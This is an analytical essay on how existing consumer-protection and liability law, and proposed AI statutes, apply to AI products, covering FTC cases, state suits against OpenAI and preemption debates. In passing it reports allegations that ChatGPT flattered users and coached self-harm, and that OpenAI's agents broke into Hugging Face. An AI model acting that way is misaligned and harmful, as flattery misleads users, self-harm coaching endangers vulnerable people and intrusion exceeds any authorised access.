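Iowa's attorney general has used the state's Consumer Fraud Act against very different businesses. In February 2026 she sued a carmaker for allegedly selling drivers' data without their knowledge, according to Orrick's *Iowa attorney general files lawsuit against automaker* (2026). She has also used the Act against Change Healthcare, over a data breach that affected nearly 2.2 million Iowans, and against OpenAI in October 2026.

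### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives people if something it says, does or leaves out is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about a point that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits to consumers or competition.

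In a deception case, the agency mostly compares a claim with the facts, but in an unfairness case it has to estimate harms and benefits. Suppose a chatbot's memory feature is worth $2 a year to each of a million users, but worsens a few users' delusions, doing $30,000 of harm to each of them. If it harms 50 people a year, the $2 million benefit exceeds the $1.5 million harm. If it harms 100, the harm is $3 million, and the feature is unfair unless users could reasonably have avoided the injury. The true number may be unknown, and officials who disagree about AI will probably disagree about the number too.

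### False claims about what AI can do

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled, and an order that became final in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that its service could match a professional.

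All five FTC commissioners, three Democrats and two Republicans, supported the DoNotPay settlement. The FTC could have brought the same case against a publisher that advertised a book of legal forms as equal to a lawyer. It did not need to decide whether DoNotPay's software was practising law, which is the difficult question in the insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's legal help.

The agency kept bringing such cases after the change of administration in January 2025. That April it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general writing. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Officials who disagree about how much to regulate AI can still agree that advertising 98% accuracy is misleading if the tool achieves only 53%.

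### When the complaint is about the system itself

A case about a system's effects can also rest on solid evidence. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that facial recognition software at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had wrongly matched thousands of customers with suspected shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused some of those customers. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. Customers had already been harmed, and they could hardly avoid software they did not know about.

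The FTC had less evidence of harm in its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. One feature could turn a few words of instruction into a detailed customer review with claims the user had never supplied, and some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive others and that the feature was unfair. The settlement, which became final that December, banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

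The FTC split three to two in *Rytr*. The Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, though they had voted for the DoNotPay settlement. They objected that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a false review written with the tool, and that the tool also had honest uses, such as helping customers describe products they had bought. The majority thought the tool had little honest value because its reviews contained made-up details about the products.

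Ferguson became chair of the FTC in January 2025. In March, President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July, told the agency to review earlier orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the original complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order burdened innovation.

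The agency had therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same feature under the same statute within about a year. The dissenters had made a respectable legal argument before they gained a majority, so the reversal was not simply a favour to the industry. But the instruction to reopen old orders covered only AI. A company under an order for selling fake reviews written by people could not have asked for the same reconsideration, so this is one of the clearer examples of a neutral rule being applied more leniently to AI.

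### From federal to state enforcement

In April 2023 the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's civil rights division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said jointly that existing law applied to automated systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The FTC's later reversal in *Rytr* did not create an exemption, but it suggested that the agency would be slower to act against a tool over what its users might do with it.

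By late 2026, states were bringing the most ambitious claims about chatbot design. The FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, but an inquiry of this kind only gathers information. The article describes Kentucky's lawsuit as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer-protection, privacy and children's laws.

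States can also threaten heavier penalties than the FTC. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of its ban on unfair or deceptive practices, while Florida can seek up to $10,000 per violation if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

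### Florida's lawsuit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, becoming the first state to sue the company. The complaint's ten counts combine consumer-protection law with tort law.

| Count | Main target | What Florida would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deception; fraudulent misrepresentation | Marketing | OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety or reliability |
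| Unfairness | Design | The design causes serious harm that users cannot avoid and its benefits do not justify, or it offends public policy and is immoral or oppressive |
| Unconscionability | Terms and design | Users had no real choice and the terms were unreasonably one-sided |
| Children's data | Data collection | OpenAI collected information from under-13s without proper notice and parental consent |
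| Strict liability for design | Design | ChatGPT is less safe than users expect, its risks exceed its benefits, or a safer design was feasible |
| Strict liability for warnings | Warnings | OpenAI did not adequately warn users of known dangers |
| Negligence; gross negligence; public nuisance | Marketing, testing and design | OpenAI was careless or reckless, or harmed public health |

The marketing claims vary in strength. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which is specific enough for a court to compare with how the chatbot treats teenagers. Altman's promise of a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" sounds more like a boast, which reasonable customers may not take literally. Florida also objects to advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, because they do not mention that it makes mistakes. As evidence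 of those mistakes, Florida cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. That study covered several companies' assistants and tested them on news, so it is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT helps to run a farm or a business.

The design claims concern the lack of effective age checks, the availability of information on self-harm and mass murder, and features that allegedly encourage compulsive use. Florida says that a memory feature, switched on by default, helped draw users into longer and more personal conversations. It also quotes OpenAI's 2025 admission that a version of GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission is good evidence that the model had a fault, but OpenAI could argue that it found the fault and told the public.

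One of Florida's allegations concerns both marketing and design. The state argues that ChatGPT deceives people by calling itself "I" and using emotional language, because this falsely suggests that it has human characteristics. If a court agreed, Florida could challenge this part of the design without having to weigh its harms against its benefits. Most adults know that a machine is answering them, so the argument seems stronger for young children and for people who have become delusional. The argument would also apply to almost every other chatbot.

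Florida's legal test for unfairness gives state officials more freedom than the FTC has. The complaint quotes the three-part test that Congress gave the FTC, but it also relies on a broader Florida test, which covers conduct that offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". People can disagree about whether an artificial friend is immoral even when they agree on its effects. Under federal law, the FTC may treat public policy as evidence but not as the main basis for finding a practice unfair.

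In the strict liability count, Florida argues that ChatGPT's dangers, including the human extinction that Altman has warned about, outweigh its benefits. A court would be unlikely to give the extinction risk much weight, because Altman's warnings were about what AI might become rather than the product people used. But no state would make this argument about a car, so it gives a jury a reason to treat AI differently even though the strict liability rule does not mention AI.

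On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*.

### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said separate lawsuits let each state use its own consumer-protection law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. The eight states' courts could therefore reach different results on the same allegations.

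Marketing is central to these cases. Arizona accuses OpenAI of deceiving its residents (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). Nebraska alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing ChatGPT was safe, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). But the alleged danger comes from the design. Nebraska says that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it feign compassion, and that the chatbot has coached users to kill themselves or harm others. Iowa's petition focuses on missing warnings and restrictions, particularly for children.

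Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which covers the design of online services rather than AI specifically. The Act may let Nebraska challenge design features directly, where another state would have to show that they were deceptive or unfair.

Some of the claims go well beyond misleading customers. The lawsuits also cover OpenAI's recent trouble with rogue agents, according to *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026). *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants a pause on testing advanced models as well as $10,000 per violation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the direct victim was another AI company, so it is harder to say which consumer OpenAI misled. A state could argue that the public relied on OpenAI's safety assurances.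 But an order to pause testing would regulate how a company develops AI, even though the statute behind it was written for ordinary commerce.

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It cited parental controls, break reminders and a teenagers' version of ChatGPT launched in August, while saying that no system can be perfect. It also said it would work with states on policies for the entire AI industry, not just one company. The new safeguards may help OpenAI resist an injunction, but they do not address claims about what it told people before August. States can also test whether the company's description of its protections is accurate.

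### Who gets sued

OpenAI's remark about "just one company" raises a fair question about neutrality, because officials choose whom to pursue. *Law Proofing the Future* lists biased enforcement as a danger of writing new laws for technology. General laws carry the same danger, especially ones as broad as a ban on immoral business practices.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, but Democratic-led states are also pursuing OpenAI. New York and California lead a separate investigation into its advertising, its efforts to keep people using its products and its treatment of minors and older people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI said in June that it was cooperating, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according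 to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

The states have treated Meta similarly. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, and that the October lawsuits against OpenAI followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. The states seem to be pursuing OpenAI more because it is another large technology company that children use than because it makes AI.

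Money may also affect which companies states pursue. In an April letter, *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked for permission to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI and perhaps sue it. The office recommended a contingent fee, which normally means that the firm is paid from what it recovers. Such arrangements help a small state pursue a very rich company, but they also make a famous company with a high valuation a more attractive target than a start-up with a worse chatbot.

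### A chatbot's promise to a customer

Customers who lose money because of a chatbot's mistake can bring their own claims without waiting for an attorney general to act. In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt consulted Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot said people could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

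In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This tort lets people recover financial losses when they reasonably rely on a careless false statement from someone who owes them a duty of care. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

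Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Moffatt had asked for about $880. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a good example of neutral treatment. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not need any. The airline would have been just as liable if a careless employee had typed the wrong policy into a web page. A shop assistant's mistake would probably have had the same result, although the legal basis for holding the employer liable might have been different.

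Liang, who sued in Hangzhou over a chatbot's false answer, lost, but his case differed from Moffatt's. Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about another institution's campus, while Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares. An airline might rely on warnings, as the Chinese company did, but a warning that every answer could be wrong is hard to reconcile with providing a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The FTC has long said that small print does not cure a misleading headline.

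### Australia's review

In October 2024, the Australian Treasury began consulting on whether the Australian Consumer Law, a technology-neutral statute, is enough for AI. The law bans misleading conduct in trade, guarantees the quality of goods and services, and makes manufacturers liable for safety defects. The Treasury asked whether the law's principles suited AI, whether consumers had adequate remedies, and how the law divided liability between manufacturers and suppliers.

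The final report, published in October 2025, concluded that the law was broadly suited to AI and that Australians had the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones. The remaining uncertainties mostly concerned digital products in general. The report was based on a consultation rather than decided cases, so it is better evidence that the law's wording can cover AI than that injured consumers will win.

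Australian courts had already applied the law on misleading conduct to a complicated algorithm. The hotel comparison website Trivago claimed to help people find the best price, but its ranking system gave weight to how much booking sites paid it for each click. In about two-thirds of listings, the offer it highlighted was not the cheapest. The Federal Court needed expert evidence about the algorithm, but it ruled against Trivago in 2020 under existing law. It later ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million.

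The quality guarantees are less certain, because they differ for goods and services. Goods must be of acceptable quality, however careful the seller was, while a supplier of services generally has to use due care and skill. The statute counts computer software as goods, and in 2016 the Federal Court applied this to games downloaded from Valve's Steam platform. A translation program installed on a phone is therefore probably goods. If the same program runs on a company's servers and is used through a browser, it may be a service. A customer who gets a useless translation might then have to show that the company was careless, even though the program and its mistake are the same.

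Liability for safety defects has similar limits. It applies only to goods, and a manufacturer has a development-risk defence, as in Europe, and a second defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods. The second defence has no exception for updates like the European Union's, so a person injured by a bad update to an AI system could face the same difficulty as in Florida.

Australia's law also had no general ban on unfair trading practices when the Treasury reported, although it prohibited unconscionable conduct. An Australian regulator could easily have brought a case like the one against DoNotPay. But to challenge a chatbot for being too agreeable, it would have had to show that the design misled people or was bad enough to be unconscionable.

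## Whether legislatures will leave the general rules alone

Australia's parliament could fill that gap by banning unfair trading practices, and any legislature could change the other general rules that now apply to AI. Predictions based on current law are useful only until that law is amended. *Law Proofing the Future*, by law professor Gregory Dickinson, cites a tracker that listed more than 150 federal AI bills in one two-year Congress. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) counts more than 1,000 AI-related drafts across the United States, most of them at the state level. Most bills never become law, and many of these AI bills do not concern liability, so the numbers are better evidence of interest than of coming change.

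### The case for restraint

Dickinson thinks legislators should usually resist writing new rules for new technologies. In this account, people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it, a pattern that goes back to the printing press. General law already punishes fraud and compensates injury whatever tool someone used, and judges can adapt it one case at a time. Dickinson accepts that the law must occasionally change, but thinks changes should be "rare, modest, and general".

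One reason is that a legislature writing rules for a fast-moving technology has to guess how it will develop. A wrong guess may lock in an early design, and agencies are slow to correct it because rulemaking has become laborious and easy to challenge. Large technology companies also care most about the details, so they lobby hardest and are likely to get rules that suit them. AI Frontiers adds that big laboratories have teams to deal with fifty sets of state rules, while small firms do not. Legislators can ease this burden by exempting small firms. New York's RAISE Act, still a bill when AI Frontiers discussed it, covered only models that took vast computing power or money to develop.

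A statute about AI also has to define AI, which negligence law does not have to do. AEI challenges readers to exclude a light switch from Colorado's definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A switch does not infer anything in the ordinary sense of the word, but a spreadsheet that recommends which customers to call is harder to exclude.

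Dickinson uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, as a case study of a special statute. The 1986 act was written for human hackers and mostly punishes people who deliberately enter a computer without permission, so it fits the incident badly if nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to break into Hugging Face. Negligence law fits better because it depends only on whether the company was careless. But negligence law might not compensate Hugging Face either if it lost only money, so both the general and the special law have this gap.

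The history of earlier technologies only partly supports Dickinson. Judges adapted negligence to cars with little help from legislatures. But legislatures replaced the general rules with special ones for factory accidents and, in Britain, for damage that aircraft cause on the ground. Those special rules have lasted about a century.

### The case that lawsuits are not enough

Ramakrishnan shares much of Dickinson's confidence in general law, and defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of general-purpose models. Negligence is flexible enough to apply to a model across different uses. It also gives more weight than strict liability does to benefits for people other than the developer and its customers. Where negligence law falls short, Ramakrishnan would mostly have judges extend it. They could, for example, allow some claims for financial or emotional harm when a model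 behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

The disagreement is about whether liability after the fact is enough by itself. Ramakrishnan argues that it can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, and calls it "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Society depends on developers to find these risks because they know the models best. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating risks properly.

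Suppose a developer can run a $1 million test that has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard. Left unfixed, the hazard would cause $50 million of harm, and fixing it would cost $20 million. The test is worth running, because testing and fixing cost $3 million on average, while the expected harm without them is $5 million.

The developer compares the $3 million with what it expects to pay in damages. If victims would win only 20% of the time, because they usually could not prove that the developer should have known about the hazard, it expects to pay $1 million without the test, so skipping the test saves it money. Testing saves the developer money only if victims of an undiscovered hazard would win more than 60% of the time.

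A defender of general law could answer that failing to test can itself be careless, so a good court would raise that percentage. Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule would also raise it, since victims would no longer need internal evidence of carelessness. But even a developer that tested thoroughly would have a reason not to publish the results, because claimants could use them to link their injuries to the model. No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has, so a firm worth $50 billion faces the same maximum loss whether it causes $50 billion of harm or $500 billion.

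The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, which is wary of expanding tort liability, also argues that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such enormous costs.

Evidence could help settle the dispute. If Ramakrishnan is right, developers' internal records should show lawyers advising against some safety tests, and companies should publish less about their models' dangers after large verdicts. Developers whose regulators require testing should not show the same decline. If Dickinson is right, special AI statutes should need to be amended or replaced soon after adoption, and small firms should fall behind larger ones where such statutes apply. Colorado replaced its AI Act in 2026, two years after adopting it, and the EU delayed parts of its Act. Both events fit Dickinson's account, although successful lobbying against a sound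 law would produce much the same result.

Both authors could also be right. A country could leave compensation to negligence law and still require developers to test their models before release. Dickinson's objections would then apply to the testing rules but not to the law on who pays for injuries.

### How neutrality became a legal test

Congress could instead stop states from making AI rules. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing certain state AI laws, as McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* recounts. With some exceptions, U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Some of the exceptions depended on whether a law treated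 AI like other technology, which judges would have had to decide case by case.

If a pedestrian sued a robotaxi company for ordinary negligence, the company would first have to show that the House ban covered the claim. DLA Piper was among the firms that raised questions about how the ban would affect liability under state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a widower sued an engine maker because a boat motor had no propeller guard. A federal statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" of their own on boat safety, and the House ban used the same pair of words. The Supreme Court let the widower sue, partly because the two words together suggested statutes and regulations rather than judge-made law.

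However, one of the House's exceptions mentions "civil liability" requirements, which suggests that the drafters expected the ban to reach some lawsuits. The word "regulating" does not settle whether the ban covers liability. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* quotes a definition broad enough to include rules that work by changing incentives, as liability does, but also gives narrower ones. According to the paper, the ban would at least cover laws that set specific standards for AI.

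If the ban did cover the pedestrian's claim, the claim could proceed only if an exception applied. The table applies the exceptions to that claim and to Rhode Island's S0358, an AI-only liability bill that AI Frontiers describes. Under the bill, an injured person who was not the system's user could sue the developer if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional. The developer could be liable even if it had taken considerable care. When a claim depended on a state of mind, the court would presume that the system had that state of mind unless the developer proved otherwise.

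| Condition in the House text | Pedestrian's negligence claim | Rhode Island's bill |
|---|---|---|
| (i) The law's main purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up procedures such as permits | Not met | Not met |
| (ii) The law puts no substantive requirement on AI, including civil liability, unless federal law imposes it or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on comparable non-AI systems | Probably met | Not met |
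| (iii) The law imposes no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable and treats AI like comparable systems | Met | Met |
| Separate exception: breaking the provision carries a criminal penalty | Not met | Not met |

The House joined the first three conditions with "and", so read literally, a law had to meet all three to qualify. Negligence law would not qualify on that reading, because it was not created mainly to help AI companies. Almost no other generally applicable law would qualify either, so the reference to such laws in condition (ii) would have almost no effect.

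Treating each condition as sufficient causes the opposite problem. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* describes laws that impose no fee or bond as exempt. On that reading, Rhode Island's bill would survive because it imposes no fee, and so would most of the laws the House wanted to block.

A judge would probably have looked for a reading that avoided both results. The most sensible one, though it departs from the House's wording, exempts a law that meets either condition (i) or both (ii) and (iii). This reading preserves the pedestrian's claim and blocks Rhode Island's bill, and it roughly matches the summary in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025).

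Even on this reading, condition (ii) would have been hard to apply. It compares AI with other "models and systems", so a human driver would not count, and it is unclear what non-AI system does a robotaxi's job. A chatbot company could also have disputed whether a search engine's functions were comparable to its own. The text also does not specify whether "in the same manner" refers to a rule's wording or its results. If jurors blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistake, a manufacturer might have argued that the state was no longer treating comparable systems equally. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would have been vulnerable too if judges adopted it only for AI models.

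The test would also have allowed states to single out AI to reduce liability but not to increase it. California's SB 813, as AI Frontiers describes it, would shield developers from liability claims if they followed standards set by third parties. A state could have argued that such a law removed a legal obstacle to AI and was therefore exempt under condition (i).

The House Rules Committee added the exception for criminal penalties shortly before the vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. The exception might have let a state get around the ban and keep an AI-only duty by making a breach of that duty a minor crime.

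Later proposals may have the same difficulty. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) finds little agreement on what "generally applicable" means, beyond that such laws do not single out AI. California's SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it imposes transparency duties on frontier AI developers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It protects musicians against unauthorised copies of their voices made with any technology, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made copying easier. Bullock also expects courts to disagree about whether an old law is generally applicable if it happens to burden AI more than other technologies.

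The Senate first tried a weaker version, which would have withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. It then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, and President Trump signed the budget bill without it on 4 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports an estimate by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that the ban would have blocked at least 200 state laws.

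### From the executive order to a new Congress

In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and attach conditions to some broadband funding. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

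An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt since the order to erase state AI laws, arguing that no president or agency can do so (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order poses little threat to ordinary negligence suits because it is aimed at AI laws.

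Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with a bipartisan discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

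That phrase avoids the House ban's awkward comparison with non-AI systems. The pedestrian's claim would be safe, since negligence law does not target AI development. Rhode Island's bill would be a closer case. It concerns injuries that finished models cause, but it is presumably also meant to change how companies build them. In July, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill based on part of the draft. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), it would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers.

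Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care sounds like negligence law, but its effect depends on who can enforce it. If injured people could sue under it, they might have much the same claim they already have in state courts. If only a federal agency could enforce it, and the override also reached state tort claims, injured people could no longer sue for compensation, although the agency would regulate the companies.

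In October, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had co-written the June draft, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan therefore supports both limiting state rules on AI development and making lawsuits easier. These positions are consistent if Congress wants a single standard for building models and still wants victims to have a remedy. The same day Trahan proposed the act, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan to deal with catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

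None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto, so a major federal liability statute in 2027 is possible but far from certain. Even if one passes, many of the injuries now before the courts would probably stay under the old law, because courts generally apply new liability rules only to later events unless the legislature clearly says otherwise.

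### What the changes would do to the general rules

An AI statute can leave the general rule almost unchanged. It may just restate the rule, but it may also adjust how the rule works or replace it with a different basis for liability.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Effect on the general rule |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force | Restates it |
| Colorado's fault-allocation rule | Enacted | Adjusts it, in discrimination cases |
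| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill | Adjusts it by extending product liability |
| CLAIM Act | Federal proposal | Adjusts it in favour of third parties |
| Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking | Federal bill | Adjusts it and adds criminal liability |
| Rhode Island's S0358 | State bill from 2025 | Replaces negligence for injured non-users |
| California's SB 813 | State bill from 2025 | Replaces liability with standards for companies that comply |

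Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

Even without AB 316, courts would rarely have accepted the argument it forbids, that a developer isn't liable because its AI agent acted alone. Air Canada tried a similar argument to disown its chatbot's promise, and lost even though no special statute barred it. AB 316 makes that result more certain, but some defendants will rephrase the argument and claim that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

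Colorado's rule is part of the 2026 law that replaced the state's AI Act. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it applies to actions under state antidiscrimination law when an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone. The court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the company that used the system. The rule would apply if a landlord's screening software rejected a tenant because of her race, but not if a driverless car hit a pedestrian.

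The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would affect far more cases. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. For claims under the Act, courts would no longer have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, as Judge Conway did in the Character.AI case. Chatbot companies could still raise the First Amendment defence she also considered, because Congress cannot remove it by statute. The bill adjusts the general rules, since it uses the familiar tests for defects, but it would still treat AI differently from conventional software. People injured by conventional software would still have to argue that it is a product.

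On 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Civil liability could help a business like Hugging Face if it covered financial losses. Criminal liability departs further from ordinary law, since carelessness with a tool is seldom a crime unless someone dies or the risk was extreme.

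AI companies have reasons to want legislation. In March 2025, OpenAI suggested that the federal government encourage developers to cooperate voluntarily on safety by offering them protection from liability, including from state rules on frontier model security. For participating companies, that could have replaced part of the general law with a federal arrangement. Hyperdimensional argues that leaving the law alone is the riskiest course for developers. Software companies have long relied on contracts in which customers accept a program as is, but no general law protects them from tort claims. If judges applied strict liability to AI, only legislation could reliably undo it.

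Legislatures have often protected new technologies from lawsuits. Hyperdimensional's examples include COVID vaccines, commercial rocket launches and websites that host other people's posts. For AI, it suggests that companies could gain protection by accepting a central regulator or meeting agreed best practices. It also suggests a more ambitious system in which AI systems would negotiate a contract for each business use, with generous terms for routine office work and stricter ones for a hospital. Developers that took part would be immune from tort claims.

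Replacing liability rules with contracts could suit two businesses, but it would serve bystanders poorly. Naibel Benavides Leon, whom a Tesla killed in Florida, had no contract with Tesla about its driver-assistance system. Hyperdimensional would let the contracts provide for third parties. But a developer and its customer would then set the compensation for a stranger's injury, and both would have an interest in keeping it low. Lawmakers could set a minimum, but the contract would then depend on a liability rule much like the one it was meant to replace.

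### Bodies that restate existing law

The American Law Institute, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce and the Law Commission of England and Wales can influence the law without passing legislation. They differ in how closely they are supposed to follow existing law.

The taskforce stays closest to the general rules, and its July 2026 statement on AI does not propose reform. Judges do not have to follow the statement, but they may well do so. In 2019 the taskforce published a similar statement that cryptocurrencies could be property, and within weeks the High Court relied on it in *AA v Persons Unknown*, a case about a ransom paid in bitcoin. If English judges treat the new statement the same way, they will have a common starting point for negligence claims over AI before many such claims reach them.

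The American Law Institute has given itself more freedom by having its AI project produce Principles, a form it generally uses to advise legislatures and agencies, or courts when a field has little established law. Because Ramakrishnan helps lead the project, the text could include proposals like the malfunction rule. A final version could make state courts more consistent with one another. If it recommended rules for AI alone, it could also spread technology-specific law without a legislative vote.

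In 2025 the Law Commission began reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which brought the EU's original product liability directive into British law. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software. Britain left the EU before the EU revised the directive, so it does not have to adopt the new definition, which covers software released after 8 December 2026. The Commission can only recommend changes, so until Parliament acts, a patient in London harmed by a faulty cancer-detection app may have to argue about whether software is a product.
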